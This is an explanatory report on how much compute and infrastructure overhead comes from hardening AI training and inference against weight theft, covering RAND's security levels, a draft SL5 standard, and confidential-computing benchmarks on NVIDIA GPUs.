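# Compute and infrastructure overhead of hardened AI training and inference

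## What a hardened AI system is and how its extra cost is counted

A hardened AI system is a set of computers that a developer has built or altered so that even a foreign intelligence service would struggle to steal the AI model on it. Hardening can include chips that encrypt data while they work on it, networks with no outside connection, caps on how much data can leave, and buildings that block radio leakage. All of these use up computing capacity or raise its price. Computing hardware is already one of the largest expenses of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their day), so a protection that adds too much to that expense will probably go unused.

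### The hardware, and why anyone would rob it

The AI models behind chatbots consist mostly of weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. Training is the long computation that sets the weights. Inference uses the finished weights to answer a request, producing text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training and inference both consist largely of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do this quickly because they perform thousands of multiplications at once.

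GPUs usually come in servers. The server tested in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has two ordinary processors (CPUs) and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. A connection called PCIe carries data between CPUs and GPUs, and NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link, carries it between GPUs. Each GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, for a total of about 1.5 terabytes, which is not much room for a large model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cites an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, takes up terabytes. Engineers therefore split large models across GPUs, commonly through tensor parallelism, which divides each layer of a model among several GPUs. These GPUs must exchange results at every layer, so anything that slows the links between them slows the model. Many servers on a shared network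 form a cluster, and a data center is the building that houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

RAND singled out the weights for protection because they embody everything that went into a model, including compute that reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights, and some inference hardware to run it. RAND put the cost of running a stolen model below half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove any safety training the developer added, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security*.

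A cap on outgoing data can do a good deal to protect model weights, because terabytes take time to copy, but it can do very little to protect ideas. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and Thiergart notes that a valuable algorithmic secret may be a couple of lines of code.

### Five security levels and one draft standard

RAND interviewed 32 experts, sorted attackers into five classes by their resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class:

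- SL1 can likely stop amateurs.
- SL2 can likely stop most professional but opportunistic attacks.
- SL3 can likely stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by leading state hacking groups, the kind that a top agency can run more than a hundred times a year.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

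Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Up to and including SL3, these mostly concern passwords, updates, monitoring and access to the weights, which should take little GPU time. Substantial hardware overhead starts at SL4, where RAND adds confidential computing (a hardware mode that keeps data and weights encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator during processing), isolated storage for the weights, and hardware-enforced limits on output rate. SL5 adds a completely isolated network and eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In May 2025, Thiergart informally guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4.

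The experts disagreed most about the measures expected to reduce productivity the most. Some told RAND that a developer could impose output limits without much harm to legitimate use, while others said the harm would be severe. Measurements and calculations can settle part of that disagreement if there is a specific design to assess.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues supplied one in March 2026 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they wrote for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI labs, data center operators and former government officials. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years, and up to $1 billion.

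The design has an outer and an inner zone. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to any outside network. AI models run research experiments there, and it can span several sites, including offices, over encrypted links. The inner zone, within the SL5 Network, consists of Weight Enclaves, which hold every system with direct access to protected weights, whether for training, inference, fine-tuning or studying a model's inner workings. Each enclave occupies a single facility, runs only tested and cryptographically signed code, and has a physical cap on outgoing data. Anything above the cap has to be moved on encrypted disks. All of this equipment is kept in rooms that follow construction rules for US intelligence facilities.

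The intended user is a lab whose AI systems have nearly taken over its own research, so its best model is worth more doing internal work than serving customers. This assumption matters for cost because an air gap is a much smaller burden on a lab that uses its models mostly internally. Thiergart had earlier listed whether inference could continue at all at SL5 as an open problem. RAND exempted production use from full isolation but called for new hardware to close the gap this left.

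The standard is at version 0.1 and is not binding. It covers only requirements with long lead times, such as construction and chip design, because Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The group warns in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive later than automated AI research. It has since moved on to prototyping mock SL5 data centers with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training program. Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, proposes a national program with the same goal in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

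Governments are acting separately and asking for less. The US standards agency NIST (2025) has a project to write security controls for AI systems, including a set for AI developers. An Illinois law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 requires large frontier developers to protect their model weights from theft (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*).

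### Where the compute goes

Hardening costs compute in five ways.

1. Chips get slower. Encryption, and the software changes it forces, leave each GPU doing less work per second.
2. Hosting gets dearer. A cloud provider may charge more for the same machine in an isolated region, a part of its estate that it separates from its commercial regions.
3. Machines sit idle. Pooling lets many jobs draw on one stock of machines, so that one job's quiet hours serve another. Walls between clusters get in the way of this, and utilization (the share of available GPU time that goes to useful work) falls.
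4. Data moves less freely. An egress limit, meaning a cap on how much data can leave in a given time, can hold up answers to users or stop distant sites from training a model together.
5. Buildings cost more, or allow less. Shielding and guarded entrances add to the construction bill, and a rule that keeps each enclave in one facility restricts where a developer can put its chips.

### The arithmetic

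Benchmarks of slower chips usually report throughput, the work done per second. A developer with a budget needs a different number, the capacity overhead: the extra hardware, in percent, that the same work requires once the protection is on. If throughput falls by a fraction x, each GPU does 1 − x of its former work. The developer then needs 1/(1 − x) times as many GPUs, an increase of

x / (1 − x).

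Asad and Grunseid found in one test that turning on confidential computing cut a GPU's throughput from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Making up for this 39% loss takes 64% more GPUs. On a well-configured server with eight GPUs, the loss was only about 3%, which 3.1% more hardware would cover. The conversion hardly matters for small losses, but a developer needs twice the hardware at a 50% loss and ten times the hardware at a 90% loss.

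Timings give the overhead without conversion. In the same study, a training step went from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, so the same training run needs 13% more GPU time.

Published figures mix the two conventions. In a different setup, Asad and Grunseid also measured 1,772 tokens per second without protection and 1,179 with it. The unprotected GPU is 50% faster, which is the same as saying the protected GPU is 33% slower. The paper's tables give this result as a "tax" of 1.50× and the drop from 11,137 to 6,805 as a "tax" of 38.9%. Comparing 50% with 39% makes the first result look worse, but making up the lost throughput takes 50% more hardware in the first case and 64% more in the second.

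Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) make a smaller error in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They divide the throughput gap by the protected throughput, get 17.7% for one model, and then write that throughput "drops by" 17.7%. The drop is 15% of the unprotected throughput, while 17.7% is the capacity overhead, which is arguably the more useful number. Operating-systems researchers know this problem well. In *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, Heiser gives the example of a job that goes from 60 to 80 seconds, a 33% slowdown that authors can understate as 25% by dividing by the new time.

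| Test | Unprotected | Protected | Throughput loss | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU, first setup | 11,137 tokens/s | 6,805 tokens/s | 38.9% | 64% |
| Asad and Grunseid, one GPU, second setup | 1,772 tokens/s | 1,179 tokens/s | 33.5% | 50% |
| Wang and colleagues, smaller model | 1,459 tokens/s | 1,239 tokens/s | 15.0% | 17.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid, training step on eight GPUs | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 11.7% | 13% |

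Heiser's deeper objection is that lost throughput can be a poor measure of added work. Suppose a network system loses 10% of its throughput while its processor goes from 60% busy to fully busy. The processor time per bit has then risen by 85%. With GPUs, lost throughput can instead overstate the added work. In the 39% case above, the GPU was busy 74% of the time before and 57% after, so its busy time per token rose by only about 26%, and the rest of the increase was waiting. But a developer pays for a GPU whether it computes or waits, so the overhead should be counted in occupied GPU time, which still gives 64%.

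The measured overhead also depends on load. With the larger of their two models, Wang and colleagues found that the protected GPU peaked at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress. The unprotected GPU handled 0.97 requests per second at that load and 1.01 with 40 in progress. The capacity overhead is therefore about 15% at 32 requests and 20% at 40, and the 20% figure is the one to use for planning.

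Separate overheads multiply. Take a hypothetical developer whose training steps run 13% longer and whose utilization falls from 80% to 70%. The drop in utilization alone requires 80/70 times the hardware, or 14% more, and the two together require 29% more. If each GPU-hour at the hardened site also costs 20% more, the bill rises by 55%, whereas adding the three overheads would give 47%.

### Costs that do not fit on one scale

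Slower chips and higher hourly prices raise a developer's running costs for as long as the protection is on. A shielded building is a one-time capital cost, so comparing it with running costs requires spreading it over the building's years of use. The building is also only part of a project's total cost. If it makes up a fifth of that total and hardening adds 30% to the cost of the building, the project becomes 6% more expensive.

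Delay is harder to quantify. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in AI chips take years to develop and that buyers cannot influence a vendor's plans after the fact. A developer that starts late may be unable to buy a missing feature in time, whatever its budget. Finally, hardening may make some work impossible. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across distant sites "may prove infeasible" under their cap on outgoing data. A percentage cannot express that loss, and an average that omits it will understate the overhead.

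The evidence is uneven. Benchmarks give the most exact numbers, but each applies to only one machine, model and software version. On NVIDIA's H100 chip, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) puts the throughput penalty at 4–8%, while Wang and colleagues' fixed-rate tests on the same type of chip give 15% and 17% after conversion. Authors may also want to report low overhead. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018) relays a common complaint among conference reviewers that researchers who propose a defense will do almost anything to keep its overhead under some arbitrary threshold. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that would presumably prefer to find that confidential computing has low overhead.

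Price lists show what a provider charges, which includes its margin as well as its costs. Usage records from shared clusters can show how much idle time splitting a cluster would cause, but most of those clusters have not been hardened. The accuracy of a calculation depends on its assumptions about traffic and model size. Construction records show actual spending, but usually on buildings that are much smaller than an AI data center or serve a different purpose. Case reports can prove that an arrangement works somewhere, but they seldom give its cost. Estimates of the total draw on all of these sources, so errors in the sources carry over into the estimates.

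## Benchmarks of confidential computing for inference on one server

Benchmarks of confidential computing (CC) on NVIDIA GPUs show inference throughput losses from zero to more than half. Most of this variation comes from differences in the serving software, the load and the number of GPUs. CC barely slows the arithmetic inside a GPU, but it slows every exchange between the GPU and the rest of the server, and some software makes far more exchanges than necessary.

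### What CC encrypts

Protection starts with the CPU. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and a similar AMD technology let a developer run its software in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with keys that the machine's operator never holds. A GPU normally reads its inputs straight from CPU memory, and this encryption shuts it out. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe NVIDIA's way around the problem, which is a staging area called a bounce buffer. Anyone on the machine can read the bounce buffer, but it only ever holds encrypted data. Sending data to the GPU takes three steps:

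1. The CPU encrypts the data inside the virtual machine and writes it to the bounce buffer.
2. The GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe.
3. The GPU decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered it, and stores it in its own protected memory.

Results return by the same route in reverse. Asad and Grunseid distinguish three kinds of traffic that CC encrypts on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300):

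- bulk copies between CPU and GPU, which carry weights, prompts and finished tokens
- the command channel, through which the CPU tells the GPU what to run next
- NVLink traffic between GPUs

The older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) leave NVLink traffic unencrypted. Their multi-GPU mode relies on assigning all eight GPUs in a server to a single virtual machine.

Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, attribute nearly all of the slowdown from confidential computing on a single GPU to the path between CPU and GPU. With confidential computing on, a B300 multiplied large matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed, but copies from the CPU slowed from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang explain that a firewall protects the GPU's own memory without encrypting it, so protecting data that stays on the GPU adds very little overhead. Confidential computing also reserves only 0.7 of the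 183 gigabytes of memory on a B200.

The slow copies usually do little harm once a server is running. The weights stay on the GPU after loading, and only a few kilobytes per token then move between the CPU and GPU (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). The copies matter more when a server moves data to CPU memory and back from its KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reread the earlier part of a conversation. In one such test on a B300, Yin and Wang found that the wait for the first token grew from 405 to 935 milliseconds.

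### Commands and CUDA graphs

A language model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one pass and produces the first token. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one step at a time, usually for many requests at once. Each decoding step can run hundreds of small GPU programs, and the CPU has to send a command to start each one.

Asad and Grunseid ran every test with CC on and with CC off, using the same server, disks, model files and GPUs. They changed only the CC setting on the GPUs and whether the virtual machine used TDX. They also rebooted before each measurement, because an early run without a reboot had shown a 16% loss when the true loss was 2%. The design isolates the effect of the whole protected setup well, but it cannot separate the effect of the GPU setting from that of TDX.

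On one B200, sending a command took 3.45 microseconds with confidential computing (CC) off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12. Asad and Grunseid tested vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, with a model of 9 billion parameters and eight requests at a time. vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, which should add about 2.2 milliseconds at 12 microseconds each. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Encryption used only 0.5% of CPU time, so the delay comes almost entirely from the fixed overhead of sending each command securely.

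CUDA graphs remove most of this overhead. CUDA is NVIDIA's programming platform, and a CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of commands that the CPU can replay by sending a single command. Asad and Grunseid wrote a test program that imitates a 36-layer model and needs about 181 commands per step. When the CPU sent the commands one by one, CC increased the time per step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds, a factor of 2.4. When the CPU replayed them as one graph, CC increased it from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or 4%.

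Real serving programs fall in between. vLLM uses CUDA graphs by default but breaks them at every attention layer (the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones), so it still sent 185 commands. With graphs switched off entirely, CC cut vLLM's output from 246 to 127 tokens per second. Verma and Drean found that switching graphs off added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decoding overhead, and they call this the worst performance mistake a CC user can make.

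Asad and Grunseid estimate from the vLLM result that each command adds 12 microseconds to a decoding step. This is a rough guide. In their own test program, 181 separate commands added 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds each. When all eight GPUs formed one protected group, a command took about 31 microseconds. The estimate could also overstate the delay on a busy server, since the CPU can often send the next commands while the GPU is still working on earlier ones.

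The delay is roughly fixed per step, so it is a smaller share of the step time when each step does more work. With eight requests, the 2.28 milliseconds equaled half of the original step time. Asad and Grunseid project that this share would fall toward 15% at production loads. Verma and Drean measured a similar effect with longer requests. On one B300, the throughput loss of a 31-billion-parameter model fell from 22% to 11% when they switched from short prompts and answers to 8,192-token prompts and 512-token answers.

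Speculative decoding, by contrast, increases the overhead of confidential computing. It speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and checking the guesses together, which requires extra communication between the CPU and GPU. In Verma and Drean's tests, it roughly tripled the single-GPU overhead, from 21–26% to about 70%. A developer that depends on the technique could therefore face much higher overhead than a benchmark without it suggests.

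### Software that waits for the GPU

The largest losses on a single GPU come from a delay when the CPU reads back the new tokens at the end of each decoding step. Serving programs normally request this copy and prepare the next step while it finishes. Under CC, the copy goes through the bounce buffer, and the request blocks the program until the copy is done. The GPU then sits idle until it gets its next instructions.

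Asad and Grunseid's 39% loss arose this way, with SGLang (another open-source serving program), an 8-billion-parameter model and 64 requests in progress. With 16 or 32 requests, the loss was 34–35%. The loss was only 1.7–2.8% for a 120-billion-parameter model whose design rules out preparing the next step early, because that model runs without overlap even when unprotected.

NVIDIA has written patches for SGLang. One moves the blocking copy to a separate thread so that the main program can continue. Another has the software use a different clock when it times GPU programs to choose the fastest version of each. CC disables the GPU's usual timers because an attacker could use precise timings to infer what the GPU is processing.

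With these patches and full CUDA graphs, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost between −0.2% and 0.6% at loads of 1 to 32 requests, which is within the noise. Across ten combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. Asad and Grunseid's reported drop from 35–39% to under 1% compares an 8-billion-parameter model with the 72-billion-parameter one, although they present it as the same workload. The larger model takes longer per step, so it would probably have lost less even without patches. A before-and-after comparison on a single GPU is better evidence. There, the patches cut the time per token under CC from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, roughly the unprotected speed.

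Yin and Wang ran vLLM on a B300 and attribute the slowdown to a different part of the software. In a detailed profile of a 27-billion-parameter model with 128 requests, CC cut throughput by 26%. Six small copies in each step, each using freshly allocated memory, took 1,389 microseconds each instead of 32. Those copies accounted for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that CC added during the profile. Yin and Wang reject slow commands as the explanation, and the 12-microsecond rule supports them, since 185 commands would explain only about a quarter of the 8.7 milliseconds that CC added to each step. The two papers used different GPUs, models and vLLM versions, so both diagnoses may be right for their own setup. A developer would have to profile its own software to find the cause of its slowdown.

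One setting recovered more than half of the loss. By default, vLLM overlaps its handling of one step's output with preparation for the next, and under CC this overlap does more harm than good. The four combinations gave these speeds:

| vLLM on one B300, 128 requests | CC off | CC on |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap on (the default) | 4,522 tokens/s | 3,550 tokens/s |
| Overlap off | 4,153 tokens/s | 4,104 tokens/s |

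With overlap off, throughput under CC was 4,104. The fair comparison is with 4,522, the unprotected result with overlap on, because nobody running an unprotected server would choose the slower setting. That makes the loss 9% and the capacity overhead 10%. Yin and Wang conclude that the overhead of CC "essentially vanishes" with overlap off, but they compare 4,104 with 4,153, the unprotected result with overlap also off, which is a difference of about 1%. Turning overlap off also cut the KV cache test under CC from 935 to 413 milliseconds, close to the unprotected 405.

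Yin and Wang wrote a patch of about 30 lines, similar to NVIDIA's, that moves the blocking copy to a separate thread. With 512 requests on a B300, it came within 8.3% of the best unprotected speed. They lost access to the B300 before they could repeat that run, and most of their B300 figures are single measurements. A version for the H200 raised protected throughput by 6–7%, which at least confirms that the method works.

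### Exchanges between GPUs

Frontier models need several GPUs, which adds overhead that single-GPU tests don't measure. Tensor parallelism requires the GPUs to exchange data at every layer, usually through an all-reduce, in which they add up their partial results and share the sum before continuing.

Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink performance on four B200s. Encryption cut bandwidth by 11–12% when the GPUs' dedicated copy hardware moved the data, and by 18% when their main processors did. For all-reduce operations, the paper lists a loss of 10%, but its bandwidths of 185 gigabytes per second without CC and 156 with it give 16%. Small messages slowed more, and the delay for a short write rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, under the question *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, puts Blackwell's encryption at or near the full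 speed of the link, which is roughly right for large transfers but misleading for small ones.

How much this affects users depends on how often the GPUs wait for each other. Asad and Grunseid's main test used MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, 6 billion of which are active for each token. They split it across eight B200s with tensor parallelism, used patched software, and sent 32 requests at a time, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. In two sessions with five repeats for each setting, CC reduced throughput by 2.8% and 3.6%.

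On four GPUs the loss was only 1.5%, because fewer GPUs took part in each exchange. The four-GPU server delivered 94% of the throughput of the eight-GPU one, so splitting this model across eight GPUs added little. A developer would get nearly twice the output from two groups of four as from one group of eight, with or without CC.

Short answers cost more. With prompts still at 1,024 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs was:

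| Answer length | Throughput loss |
|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| 512 tokens | 10.1% |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 1.1% |

Prefill is the reason the loss shrinks as answers get longer. It sends results for the entire prompt over NVLink at once, and the GPUs have to wait for them. Each decoding step sends much less, so the delay from prefill is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. The decline is real, but the last figure is probably too low. It comes from a single run of the same setup that lost 2.8% and 3.6% in the repeated sessions, and another single run gave 4.8%. The loss for long answers is therefore closer to 3% than to 1%.

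Other ways of dividing a model need fewer exchanges. Expert parallelism places different experts (sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens) on different GPUs, and data parallelism gives each GPU its own requests. Asad and Grunseid compared a model that used tensor parallelism for its attention layers with one that avoided it, using answers of 256 tokens. As prompts grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, the loss rose from 9.0% to 14.5% for the model with tensor parallelism and fell from 11.1% to 1.9% for the other. They attribute this to how the models were divided. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and ran on different numbers of GPUs, which weakens the comparison.

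Verma and Drean question how much of the multi-GPU overhead comes from encryption. Under CC, each small exchange between GPUs took 10–15 microseconds longer on eight B300s and 9–13 microseconds longer on eight H200s, even though Hopper GPUs like the H200 do not encrypt NVLink traffic. They suspect that NVIDIA's secure firmware adds a fixed setup delay to every exchange. If so, faster encryption would do little to speed up the small exchanges that dominate decoding, but using fewer, larger exchanges would reduce the total delay.

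Slow commands and slow exchanges can together cause a large slowdown in unpatched vLLM. When Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, was split across eight B300s and served one short request at a time, confidential computing made tokens take 118% longer to arrive, and the server kept 52% of its decoding throughput. With 32 longer requests, tokens took 49% longer and the server kept 70%. A four-way split kept more throughput than an eight-way split at every load compared, with 59% against 46% for one request and 73% against 68% for 128.

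On Blackwell, CC also disables multicast, a function that lets the NVSwitch chips connecting the GPUs add up partial results so that the GPUs don't have to. NVIDIA's documentation recommends multicast particularly for all-reduce operations. With CC on, the switch lies outside the protected area and receives only encrypted data, which it cannot add, so the GPUs do the work. Verma and Drean expect NVIDIA to fix the slow commands eventually but regard the loss of multicast as more structural. They give no separate figure for the overhead this loss adds, so its share of the total is unknown.

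### NVIDIA's 98% and the Hopper studies

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance under confidential computing. NVIDIA tested Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model, on a B300 server with patched SGLang, using seven loads from 4 to 256 requests at each of two prompt lengths. Throughput fell by 2.0–7.5% with prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 1.0–3.6% with prompts of 8,192. Only two of the fourteen results reach 98%, and the average is about 96%.

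These figures are consistent with Asad and Grunseid's. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens and 32 requests, NVIDIA measured a loss of 6.3%, while Asad and Grunseid, using a different chip and model, measured 5.2% in one run and 7.0% in another. The agreement is encouraging, though both teams used patches from NVIDIA.

Every answer in NVIDIA's test was 1,024 tokens long, so the test did not cover short answers, for which Asad and Grunseid measured the largest overhead. NVIDIA lists time to first token among its metrics but gives no results for it. The unprotected baseline also ran without SGLang's symmetric memory option, which can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A better-tuned baseline might have shown a larger overhead.

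Wang and colleagues tested Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on a commercially available Google Cloud machine with one H100 under TDX. One experiment sent requests at a fixed rate. The other kept a fixed number of requests in progress and averaged three trials for each load. At the fixed rate, confidential computing raised the average time to first token by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen3.

Those two percentages are poor guides to what a user would notice. Even without CC, requests to the smaller model waited an average of 280 seconds for their first token, so the server was badly overloaded, and the rise to 341 seconds with CC mostly reflects a longer queue. The overload makes the throughput losses from the same test, 15% and 17%, more useful for planning because they reflect each server's maximum throughput.

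The second experiment included loads near that limit. With 32 requests to the larger model, the median wait for a first token was 2.9 seconds without CC and 20.8 seconds with it, because only the protected GPU had reached its peak. At higher loads, where both GPUs were at their peak, the gap narrowed to about 10%. Wang and colleagues recommend 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. They did not profile the system, so their data cannot show whether patches would have reduced the loss.

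Earlier Hopper results were more favorable. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reported losses below 7% for typical requests. On an H100 handling one request at a time, a model with 8 billion parameters lost 6.9%, one with 14 billion lost 4.6%, and a compressed one with 70 billion lost nothing measurable. On an H200, the losses were 8.8%, 6.2% and 2.3%. The H100 result for the largest model is weak evidence of low overhead, because the model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second. Each token took around 400 milliseconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds would have been too small to detect.

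The relative overhead of confidential computing is larger on faster chips because its fixed delays stay about the same while everything else speeds up. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10% on NVIDIA's slower RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on a B300, though the two chips needed different versions of vLLM. Verma and Drean suggest planning for losses of about 14% on Hopper and 25–30% on Blackwell at full load with unpatched software. A result from 2024 is therefore a poor basis for planning a cluster today.

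| Benchmark | Hardware and software | Throughput loss | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, unpatched SGLang | 34–39% | 52–64% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, patched SGLang, up to 32 requests | under 1% | under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang, answers of 2,048 tokens (repeated runs) | 2.8–3.6% | 2.9–3.7% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang, answers of 256 tokens | 14% | 17% |
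| NVIDIA | B300 server, patched SGLang | 1.0–7.5% | 1.0–8.1% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300, vLLM, four models decoding | 13–28% | 15–38% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, unpatched vLLM, 1–32 requests | 30–48% | 43–92% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, fixed request rate | 15–17% | 18–21% |
| Zhu and colleagues | One H100 or H200, one request at a time | 0–9% | 0–10% |

Most of these authors, like Asad and Grunseid, have a commercial interest in CC. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which sells inference under CC, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, another CC company. Yin also worked on the 2024 Hopper study, which received a grant from the GPU cloud company io.net. NVIDIA sells the chips. Wang and colleagues, who work at Anonym and Mozilla, have no such obvious stake. Not all of these interests favor reporting low overhead, though. Tinfoil and Phala both reported large losses on standard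 software, which makes their skill at reducing those losses more valuable.

The rows with patched software are the most relevant to a frontier developer, since it can afford engineers to maintain the patches. Based on those rows, it would probably need roughly 3–8% more inference hardware when answers are long. The overhead could be higher at the kind of lab the draft SL5 standard is written for, where AI systems do most of the research. If those systems mostly read new material and write short replies, their work is more like the 14% case than the 3% case. None of these benchmarks used a frontier developer's own models or serving software.

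New hardware may reduce the overhead. The TDISP standard lets a GPU join the protected area directly and encrypt its traffic in hardware, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. The CPU, GPU and drivers must all support TDISP, and Asad and Grunseid's server did not yet support it. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises performance comparable to unencrypted operation for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, but gives no measurements.

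### What the protection leaves out

These studies measure the overhead of confidential computing but do not test whether it would stop an attacker. Asad and Grunseid state this explicitly. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot turned off, which would otherwise stop a machine from starting unsigned software, and do not claim that their setup was secure.

By NVIDIA's own description, CC protects against fewer threats than SL5 requires. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, CC is meant to withstand software attacks and "basic" physical ones, such as attaching a device to a PCIe or memory connection to record the traffic. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and attempts to shut the system down. An attacker with a thousand experts and a billion dollars could presumably carry out a sophisticated physical attack on any machine within reach, so a developer that uses CC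 still has to pay for guarded rooms. This limit also matters when a developer places its weights on customers' machines, a use for which NVIDIA markets CC.

NVIDIA notes that its confidential containers, which package software to run under confidential computing, do not protect against flaws in the application or secure networks and storage outside the protected area. On servers with several B300s, Yin and Wang found that attestation (the signed hardware report on what a protected system is running) does not cover the software that configures the NVSwitch chips. The machine's operator controls this software, which sets where traffic between GPUs can go.

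## Benchmarks of confidential training, model loading and links between servers

Confidential computing (CC) slows training more than it slows well-configured inference. In published measurements on single servers with eight GPUs, training took 11–48% more GPU time with CC. These measurements don't cover the links between servers, where CC may slow training most, and a frontier training run can span thousands of servers.

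### Why training is more exposed

A training run repeats the same step, often millions of times. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of examples and makes predictions. In the backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, the GPUs work back through the layers to compute gradients, the values used to adjust each weight to reduce the error. A short update then changes the weights.

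GPUs that share a training step have to exchange data, and the amount depends on how they divide the work. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes its own examples. The GPUs then add up their gradients to keep the copies identical, exchanging about one number per weight at every step. With tensor parallelism, they exchange activations (the intermediate results one layer passes to the next) at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes.

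In inference, traffic is heavy during prefill and lighter during decoding, so long answers lower the average. Training has no decoding phase, so every step resembles prefill, with large exchanges that the GPUs often have to wait for.

### Measurements on eight GPUs

Asad and Grunseid trained two in-house models on eight B200s using Megatron, NVIDIA's software for large-scale training. One was a dense model, which uses all of its 41 billion parameters for every token. With tensor parallelism and the 16-bit number format bf16, CC made each of its training steps 13% longer. The other was a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion parameters, and CC lengthened its steps by 11%, from 2.16 to 2.40 seconds.

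CC slowed the dense model more in FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up arithmetic, than in bf16. Its FP8 step went from 14.5 to 18.0 seconds, an increase of 24%. Even without CC, the FP8 step was slower than the 13.95-second bf16 step, so a developer would have had no speed reason to train this model in FP8. Asad and Grunseid attribute the larger slowdown to exchanges between GPUs, which take up a larger share of a shorter step. That may be true where FP8 does shorten the step, but these runs do not test it.

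Asad and Grunseid's NVLink measurements cast doubt on their view that encrypted traffic between GPUs causes all of the training overhead. In the tests most like a training exchange, encryption cut bandwidth by 16–18%, so the transfers took 19–22% longer. For slower transfers alone to make the whole step 13% longer, the GPUs would have to spend about 60–70% of an unprotected step waiting for them. With FP8, the step time increased by 24%, more than the transfer time did, so slower transfers could not explain the increase even if the step consisted of nothing else. The fixed delays that CC adds to each command and each exchange probably account for much of the rest.

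Verma and Drean measured higher overhead when they fine-tuned the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B on eight H200s and Llama 3.3 70B on eight B300s. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

| Benchmark | Hardware | Training run | Throughput loss | Extra hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Mixture-of-experts, about 43B | 10% | 11% |
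| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Dense 41B, bf16 | 12% | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Dense 41B, FP8 | 19% | 24% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 18% | 22% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 21% | 27% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 30% | 42% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 32% | 48% |

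The LoRA results are further evidence that fixed delays are the main cause of the slowdown. LoRA lost more speed than full fine-tuning on both servers, although it produces gradients for only a tiny fraction of the weights. If the volume of gradients were the main cause, LoRA should have lost less. Verma and Drean attribute the result to LoRA reducing the computation in each step but leaving most of the coordination around it, so the same delays take up a larger share of the time.

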